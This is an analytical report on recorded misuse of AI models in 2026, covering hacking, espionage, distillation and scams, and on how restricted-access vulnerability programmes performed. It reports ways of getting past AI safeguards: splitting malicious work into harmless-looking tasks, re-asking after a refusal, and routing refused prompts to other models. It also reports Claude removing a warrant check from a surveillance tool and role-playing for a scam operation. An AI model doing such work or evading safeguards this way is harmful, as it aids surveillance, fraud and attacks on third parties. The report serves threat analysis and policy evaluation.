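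The April incident also counts mildly against the claim. The Discord group kept its access for two weeks even though Anthropic had few Mythos Preview customers to watch, but Anthropic may have noticed the group without announcing it. Checking requests would have helped little, since the group reportedly asked for nothing harmful. Anthropic would have had a better chance of catching the group by investigating why several outsiders were suddenly using a contractor's credentials.

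## Misuse recorded on generally available models

The main evidence of misuse under general release comes from developers' threat reports, which describe customers who broke the rules and what the developer did about them. The reports cover hacking, espionage, propaganda, fraud and attempts to copy a model, but they include only misuse that a developer noticed and chose to publish.

### The threat reports of 2026

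Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most detailed account, covering activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of it except one attempt to copy a model took place on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the model lines below Fable and Mythos. This is fairly weak evidence that Fable's strict safeguards deter criminals, because Fable was on sale for only about nine weeks of those nine months and attackers had cheaper models to choose from.

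Companies disagree about what typical misuse looks like. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) found in March that most malicious use consisted of producing text, code or media, such as phishing messages and summaries of stolen data. In most of Anthropic's hacking cases, by contrast, the attackers had AI carry out or coordinate the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it stole. The November update in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Attackers' methods probably changed over the year, but part of the difference is due to Anthropic's choice of cases, since it published its most notable ones and warned that they were not typical.

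OpenAI's reports include more of the simpler kinds of misuse. In February the company banned romance scammers and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). In June it described accounts, probably from China, that wrote social media comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices (OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*). In August it banned accounts belonging to a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

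Attacks carried out mostly by the model first appeared in Anthropic's reports in 2025. That August, the company described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in an extortion campaign. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* puts the number of targets at 17 or more organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude made some of the decisions about which data to steal and analysed victims' finances to set the ransom, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

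In November 2025 Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Claude to carry out autonomous attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, doing the same. One reason is that anyone can now download free software for coordinating AI agents in an attack.

### Six cases from 2026

The first five cases come from Anthropic's September report and the sixth from OpenAI.

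A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic linked to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, used AI at every stage of its operations. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Defenders normally gain time by detecting an attacker's tools, because the attacker then has to build new ones, but this group had largely automated that work.

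ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless it is paid. People whom Anthropic suspects of being its affiliates used Claude to break into several companies. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also broke into a software company and obtained the data of roughly 200 of its customers. The suspected affiliates stole victims' API keys too, and used one of the keys to run further attacks for about three weeks.

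A French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, worked alone against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, mixing the requests in with those of the keys' owners, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, some of which covered people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a search site where visitors could look up people connected with the targeted movement.

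A single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used the model to write a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that compiles a dossier on any phone number.

In the fifth case, an online platform let dozens of life scientists use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. One request was for help with a grant application for research at a military institute to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can support vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's classifier blocked all the exchanges connected with the application, but Claude later helped edit papers from the same line of research.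 The papers described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian propaganda campaign in Latin America that used a fake research organisation, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, among other things. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of their work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Much of the organisation's published material was the employees' own research, so ChatGPT was only one of several tools.

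| Case | Model | When and how the developer found it | Response | What the actor did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | Claude | By August 2026; method not given | Disrupted the operation and shared intelligence | Not reported |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude | By August 2026; method not given | Banned accounts, contacted victims and authorities | Had already switched to victims' keys during attacks |
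| Hacktivist | Claude | Spring 2026; method not given | Disrupted the campaign | Not reported |
| Surveillance in Mali | Claude | By July 2026; method not given | Banned the account | Platform still runs on local models |
| Virology platform | Claude | May 2026; a classifier blocked a request | Banned accounts, helped take down relay networks | Returned within days; sent refused requests to other models |
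| Propaganda in Latin America | ChatGPT | Reported in October 2026 | Banned accounts | Not reported |

Anthropic does not explain how it found the activity in four of its five cases. The method matters for judging self-enforcement, because a developer whose own software catches an attacker can probably catch the next one. If the developer learns of an attack from the victim, it has already failed to prevent it.

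The best evidence on what a ban achieves comes from the virology platform, whose operator was back within days of the May ban and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator also set the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and tested that prompts Claude would refuse never reached it. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention, which made their activity harder to investigate.

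The Mali case shows a different limit. Claude had already helped write the software and the intelligence service no longer needed the model, so the ban came too late to affect the people under surveillance.

### Fraudulent accounts and copied models

The largest abuses by volume are attempts at distillation, or copying a model from its answers. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not serve China, so the developers should not have had accounts.

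The campaign averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer could send in a few weeks. A limit on each account's use that was low enough to catch the campaign would therefore also have restricted ordinary customers. Links between the accounts exposed them, and Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one by one.

The campaigns continued. By September Anthropic had attributed further ones to seven Chinese companies, and it published totals for five of them. The daily averages below are simple divisions, because the periods differ a great deal:

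| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 | 5,380, used to relay customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 | No figure |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 | 273, over ten days |
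| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. The companies mostly got their accounts from proxy services, which open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen cards and then sell access. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company to collect other people's conversations with American models.

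These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and has a commercial interest in stopping them. But other developers have reported the same problem. OpenAI identified more than 15,000 accounts involved in an attempt to distil ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities.

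There is therefore strong evidence that sign-up checks were weak. A criminal could certainly open one account under a false name if a company could open thousands. It is less clear how much new harm the distillation did. Distillation does not injure anyone directly, but Anthropic's research found that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the collected conversations contain little about either subject. The copy also does not inherit Claude's safeguards.

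Zhipu's campaign was also a rare test of Fable's safeguards against a determined opponent. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but the safeguards degraded the attempt until it gave up. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Zhipu still got training material for hacking from a leading model. Strict safeguards can therefore protect one developer's model without doing much to stop an attacker who has alternatives.

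### Gemini, DeepSeek and open-weight models

Attackers have also built general models into malware. Google reported in February that some malware sends requests to Gemini while it runs and receives code for its next task, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026). The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* describes an earlier Google report, from November 2025, which found malware that used Gemini or Qwen2.5-Coder, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. Google can close the account behind requests to Gemini, which may break the malware, but Alibaba cannot cut off a downloaded copy of Qwen.

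Outsiders sometimes find AI-assisted attacks before the model's developer does, or when the developer misses them entirely. Amazon reported that an attacker used several commercial AI services in a campaign that breached more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, according to Fixed Intel. In May Google announced its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks finding it may have prevented that. Investigators who find an exploit usually have only the finished code, which rarely shows which model helped write it or whether that model was restricted, on general sale or downloaded.

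Anthropic says that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, which let Anthropic see misuse it would otherwise have missed. One person, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi when they asked whether someone under video surveillance was behaving abnormally. Engineers who thought they were using DeepSeek were building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau, with a tool to compare people's movements with police records.

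Many attackers use more than one model. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that they may use different models at different points in an operation. One China-based dating app studio used three models. In a two-week period in April, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users, another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and a third model made the pictures. Each developer could see only its own part. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and it stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, even when users said they were seriously ill.

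### What the numbers can show

Few developers publish how many accounts they ban, and the published counts measure different things. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware and other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Other counts cover single operations. Anthropic banned 16 accounts run by two linked Iranian surveillance units, and found that one propagandist in Bangladesh had rotated through 29. Adding these counts together would be meaningless, because an account can belong to a lone amateur, a person with many other accounts or a whole company.

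A published record depends on three things:

published cases = actual misuse × share detected × share published

In a hypothetical example, one developer has 100 abusive customers, detects 60% of them and publishes half of those cases, so it reports 30. A second developer has 300 abusive customers, detects 5% and publishes a third of those cases, so it reports five. The first reports six times as many cases, though it has a third as many abusive customers. Anthropic's report may therefore be long because criminals prefer Claude, because Anthropic looks harder for misuse, or only because it publishes more of what it finds. A company that releases open weights and keeps no logs could honestly report no cases.

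The same problem affects comparisons over time. Anthropic's five totals for distillation add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. Distillation may have increased that much, but Anthropic had also strengthened its detection classifiers in the meantime.

Counts of recorded misuse are minimums. At least 832 accounts violated Anthropic's hacking rules in the year to March 2026, and one hacktivist broke into at least 14 organisations. These counts do not show what share of customers misuse a model or how many misusers were never caught. They also do not measure how much harm the model added, since some of these attackers would have broken in without it.

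Anthropic has published one figure that is closer to a rate. It searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Because the search covered a fixed period and a defined group, Anthropic could repeat it to see whether the number had changed. The search would still miss institutions that had hidden their identity well.

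The cases that outsiders find could be used to estimate how many developers miss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that journalists and security firms independently find 20 operations that used a model, and the developer had already banned eight of them. This suggests that the developer catches about 40%. If it had banned 200 operations in total, the estimate for all operations would be about 500. The real figure would probably be higher, because outsiders and developers both tend to find the careless operations. The developer would also need the outsiders' list and have to admit which cases it had missed.

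The September report has some data for such a comparison. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in the report only after an outside tip. In the Central African Republic case, the tip came from a group investigating Wagner, the Russian mercenary organisation. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI passed on information about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban. Nine cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that Anthropic's own monitoring misses a meaningful share of operations.

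Influence operations also show why a case count is a poor measure of harm. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement. One French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, apparently to almost no effect. The propaganda that reached people mostly went out through established state media, which already had an audience.

### Whether vetting would have stopped them

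Vetting could mean checking the identity of everyone who signs up, or reserving help with hacking and biology for approved users. These two measures would have stopped different cases of misuse.

An identity check for all customers would probably have done the most to hinder distillation, because opening 5,000 accounts is much harder if each needs a real person with a real document. Anthropic already demands identification from accounts that it suspects of reselling access or operating from unsupported countries. But criminals can beat such checks. One Russian-speaking criminal used automated tools to get past identity verification on currency exchanges and online marketplaces, and also captured the verified sessions of people who had been tricked into completing a genuine check.

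Checking new customers would not have affected the hacktivist or the ShinyHunters affiliates while they were using stolen keys, because the keys belonged to honest businesses that would have passed. Better protection of keys, such as the seven-day limit that Anthropic sets for members of its verification programme, would have helped more. However, the hacktivist used software that continually searched for new keys and switched between them.

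Reserving advanced hacking help for approved users would have made those stolen keys less useful, since an ordinary customer's key would come with strict safeguards. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw, and it worked on at least four websites. A group that included two students in China had Claude search for flaws in security products around the clock, which produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Fable's classifiers are supposed to block both kinds of work, which approved testers need. A vetted tier, with strict safeguards for everyone else, would probably have prevented the most dangerous help the model gave in these two cases.

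None of the hacking operations in Anthropic's report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly used stolen passwords, phishing and systems that owners had not patched, and Claude made the work faster by writing scripts, reading unfamiliar systems and sorting stolen data. Engineers ask for the same help every day, so an AI developer could not restrict it without withdrawing the model from general sale. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently once the malware developer split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks.

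The consultant in Mali would probably have passed an identity check and never needed a restricted tier, because writing a database application is ordinary programming. The same is true of propagandists, who mainly need text. A developer would have to investigate every customer's purpose to stop them, which no company with millions of users could do thoroughly.

The clearest argument for vetting users comes from biology. A researcher in an unsupported country spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, but the classifiers on stronger models confined this work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. In another case, a customer of an access reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken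 the virus. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably tell intent from such requests, and that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. The company sells access to such a programme, but its reasoning is convincing here, because an institution's identity and location were what made these requests suspicious.

Vetting also gives attackers a reason to target whoever holds the restricted model. The criminal who had got past the identity checks attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, including some through the kind of outside supplier through which the Discord group got into Mythos Preview, but none worked.

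## What restricted access has achieved

The main case for restricting access is the head-start argument: defenders get a dangerous capability before attackers do and use the time to fix their software. It depends on four premises:

1. Attackers cannot get a comparable capability from another source during the head start.
2. The admitted defenders use the model to find flaws in software that matters.
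3. Software makers fix those flaws, and users install the fixes, before the head start ends.
4. The gain is greater than the loss to honest defenders who have to wait.

Project Glasswing is the best test of restricted access so far, because Anthropic withheld a whole model from general release and has published counts of the flaws found. Partners clearly used the model, but open-source maintainers have patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

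### Whether attackers could get the same capability elsewhere

Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits but much less clearly one in finding flaws, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public with safeguards, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was probably a few months, but the intervals overlap.

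Some early comparisons found the two models about equal. Epoch explains that testers used either an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one partners received, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The models' results differed on harder tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's simulations, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

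To study how well the model finds flaws, Epoch counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations added to the public CVE catalogue. In April the count was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic also gave partners free credits, so they were searching much harder as well as using a better model. The increase does not show what an older model would have found on the same budget.

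An older model would probably have found many vulnerabilities too. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which was generally available, had already found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Epoch also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview examined it. Of Mythos Preview's five reports, one was a low-severity vulnerability and the other four were not vulnerabilities.

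The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), writing that the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models is "just not true". Epoch's evidence supports a weaker claim, that nobody has shown a large advantage on a fixed budget. Epoch also found that Mythos Preview produced fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. Fewer false alarms save defenders a good deal of work, even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors.

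### How quickly rivals caught up

Attackers benefit most from open-weight models. Several groups have estimated how far these trail the best closed ones:

| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
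| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release |

The first two rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. In AISI's internal tests of models released from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open models also cost less to run. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals just by asking again.

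CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2's developer, Zhipu (Z.ai), released GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test that uses known vulnerabilities. Epoch considers CyberGym nearly useless for separating the best models because they score close to the maximum. GLM-5.3 scored below both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026) placed GLM-5.3 well behind the leading closed models on Epoch's broader index.

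Open models may have caught up more fully on some kinds of flaw. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, by the code-scanning company Semgrep, reports a test in which models looked for a common flaw that lets a website's users open other people's records by changing an identifier. GLM-5.3 scored 23.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 23.6%, and GLM-5.3 cost about a seventh as much per real flaw found. However, the older GLM-5.2 did better than both, and Semgrep warned that results vary a lot between runs.

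*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the shortest lag between closed and open models. For each open model, Raschka, an AI researcher, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached its score. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 because no better open model had appeared. This measure covers general ability and excludes models that the public could not use, so it is of little use for judging a restricted model's lead in hacking.

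On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. The prediction has held fairly well so far, though the first rivals arrived slightly early. OpenAI released Astra, with strong safeguards, in September. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Two rivals are fewer than the "many" Anthropic predicted, but the predicted period runs until June 2027.

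Attackers therefore lacked a freely downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview for at most about seven months after its announcement. The premise is reasonably sound for exploit writing during that time, but much weaker for finding flaws, because attackers could already use public models for that.

### What the partners found

According to Anthropic, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. It thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

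Mozilla offers the clearest public case of a defender finding and fixing flaws quickly. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos Preview, about twelve times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148. The model may not account for the whole difference, because Mozilla had learned from the earlier round and may have searched much harder in the second. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

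Mozilla also learned which of its defences worked. Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, an isolated process that limits what a malicious page can do. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla let the model rewrite the code inside the sandbox, as an attacker who had taken over that process could, and then try to break out. The model found bugs that older automated testing rarely catches. But it could not repeat a kind of escape that researchers had reported in recent years, because Mozilla had changed Firefox's design to rule it out instead of fixing each case. Unlike finding flaws one by one, a design change like this does not depend on a head start, because it keeps working after attackers get better models.

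Outsiders cannot check the figure of 10,000. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that they can measure only the open-source part of the work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software quietly. Anthropic's update also gives no common rule for how partners graded severity. Of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. If the partners relied on the model's ratings and the same correction applied, the total would still be about 6,200.

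By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This figure seems to cover all severities, so it should not be compared with the 10,000.

At the April launch, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which vulnerabilities partners had fixed. It published an update in May, within the deadline, but put off most of the detail until users had widely installed the patches. It does not appear to have published a fuller report since.

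OpenAI has published even less about what Daybreak's members have found, and there seems to be no count comparable to Glasswing's. The nearest thing is OpenAI's own Linux test of GPT-6 Cyber. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, reports that OpenAI's system also wrote a patch for each flaw and that the run cost $1.2 million, which is about $1,270 per exploit. The test shows what the model can do, but not that approved defenders have made anyone safer.

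### Why patching fell behind

Finding a flaw used to require scarce expertise, and the later steps could usually keep up. A model can now produce thousands of reports in a few weeks, but people still do most of the work that follows. For open-source software, it goes like this:

1. A Claude model identifies a possible vulnerability, which Anthropic calls a candidate.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges its severity and writes a report. Anthropic sends some candidates straight to the maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for that.
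3. The maintainers decide whether the flaw matters, then write, test and release a fix.
4. Users install the new version.

Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, preserves the May figures (Coopersmith, 2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
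| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the backlog tripled. If Anthropic stopped reporting today and patching continued at the same rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years. Some reports are wrong and need no patch, so the real backlog is smaller, though probably still substantial.

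In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before the finder publishes a flaw. Some maintainers patch without announcing it, so the count is too low. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also already overloaded, partly by poor bug reports that other people had generated with AI. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

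The 90-day period can no longer explain much, because it had ended by 20 August for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch in November. Overload is a more convincing explanation, since companies that scan their own code don't have to wait for volunteers and moved much faster. Customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

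Anthropic also has a backlog of findings to report. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the checked findings to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, and delay makes that more likely because other researchers keep finding the same flaws. According to VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

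VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic of the numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. This weakens Epoch's view that Mythos Preview is better at judging severity, although earlier models may have been even worse.

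VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also questioned the dashboard's "true positive rate" of 94.2%, given that Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic defines the rate as the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real, including flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer won't fix. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful the findings are to maintainers. For example, the curl project decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

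In the same article, VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, against the dashboard's 629. Its count comes from the disclosure ledger, where Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report and adds the details later. The fingerprints let outsiders check that Anthropic hasn't changed a finding before publishing its details. VulnCheck concluded that maintainers had made only 15 more fixes since September, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 over roughly the same period. Anthropic should explain the difference. Until it does, 629 is the better estimate, though outsiders can trace only 217 fixes. By either count, maintainers have patched less than 2% of the candidates.

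### When a fix helps the attacker

Attackers can compare a program's code before and after a patch, find the flaw that was fixed and write an exploit for systems that have not yet installed the patch. This used to need rare skills. When Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, the model built eight working exploits without help. It also built eight exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, where the source code is not public, and these gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also do this with their safeguards off, though less often.

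By October an open-weight model could also turn published fixes into exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and they needed only one click from the victim. Fixing more flaws therefore also gives attackers more to study, and the danger grows if users are slow to update.

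For this reason, the head start has to last long enough for developers to write fixes and for users to install them. The blogger jyn argued in September that the release of GLM 5.3-flash, a cheap model capable of dangerous hacking, meant Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time, and that the remaining hard part was deploying the fixes. This seems right for open-source software and for organisations that update slowly, but less so for Firefox, which can send fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

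People who find flaws are also becoming less willing to wait for a patch. According to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026), Google's bug-hunting team will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut this to 30 days in 2028. A deadline puts pressure on a company that has neglected a report, but a volunteer with 50 reports waiting may miss it.

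### The defenders who had to wait

The head start was much shorter for defenders who got access later. The table counts the days from each group's first access until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights:

| Group | Access from | Days before 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's launch partners | 7 April | 211 |
| Partners added in June | 2 June | 155 |
| Claude Security customers, who got findings only | 21 August | 75 |
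| Security teams admitted through the Cyber Verification Program | From 6 October | 29 at most |

These figures are generous, because attackers could already use the model through Moonshot's API, and other models before that. In Anthropic's defence, access widened within months from about 50 organisations to any security team that could pass the checks. But a small firm that got Mythos in October had four weeks before anyone with enough hardware could run a similar model, while a launch partner had seven months.

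Zhipu's own restriction was even shorter: it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. Anthropic gives two weeks as the average time to patch a single severe flaw, so Zhipu's partners could have fixed little before the weights came out.

How much the excluded defenders lost depends on how much better Mythos was than the models they could buy. If public models find flaws nearly as well, a small firm lost little by waiting, but the launch partners also gained little from the restricted model. In that case, most of Glasswing's results came from free credits and organised effort, which Anthropic could have provided with a public model. If Mythos was far better at finding flaws, the partners' gain and everyone else's loss were both large. Epoch's evidence is closer to the first case, in which public models are nearly as good, but excluded testers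 also went without Mythos's help in writing exploits, which was the help Anthropic had the best reason to withhold.

The dashboard's totals combine findings from Mythos Preview, later Mythos models and ordinary Claude models, which makes it hard to tell how much the restricted model added. Separate totals, with the money spent on each, would show this.

Critics also suspect that developers restrict their models for profit. In *The Unbearable Cheapness of Open Weight Models*, O'Claire (2026) compares gated models to luxury handbags, which companies keep scarce so they can charge more, and notes that Anthropic charged about 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek. The prices compared, $5.00 and $0.09, are both well below the $25 that Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, so the gap existed on ordinary models too and does not show that restriction caused it. Anthropic also put most of Mythos's abilities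 on general sale nine weeks after announcing it, probably sooner than a company that mainly wanted scarcity would have done. It now charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2.

The objection that Glasswing served as publicity is harder to dismiss. Schneier called it "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic asked people to trust its figures without releasing details. Anthropic had a reason not to publish unpatched flaws, but it could have published the total number of flaws for each partner, or the number each had fixed, without telling attackers where to look.

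### Flaws found and attacks prevented

The results counted so far are all flaws found, reported or patched. There is almost no direct evidence that restricted access has led to fewer or less damaging attacks, which is the outcome that matters. In the best single case in Anthropic's update, Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had broken into a customer's email, but this did not involve finding vulnerabilities in software.

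The number of flaws patched can be much larger than the number attackers would have exploited. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities newly known to have been exploited was about 1.4% of the number newly published. If that rate applied to the 629 patched open-source flaws, roughly nine would have been exploited without the patches. The true number could be lower, because attackers might never have found some of these flaws, or much higher, because attackers with better models will find more. Each exploited flaw could also affect anything from one website to a million computers.

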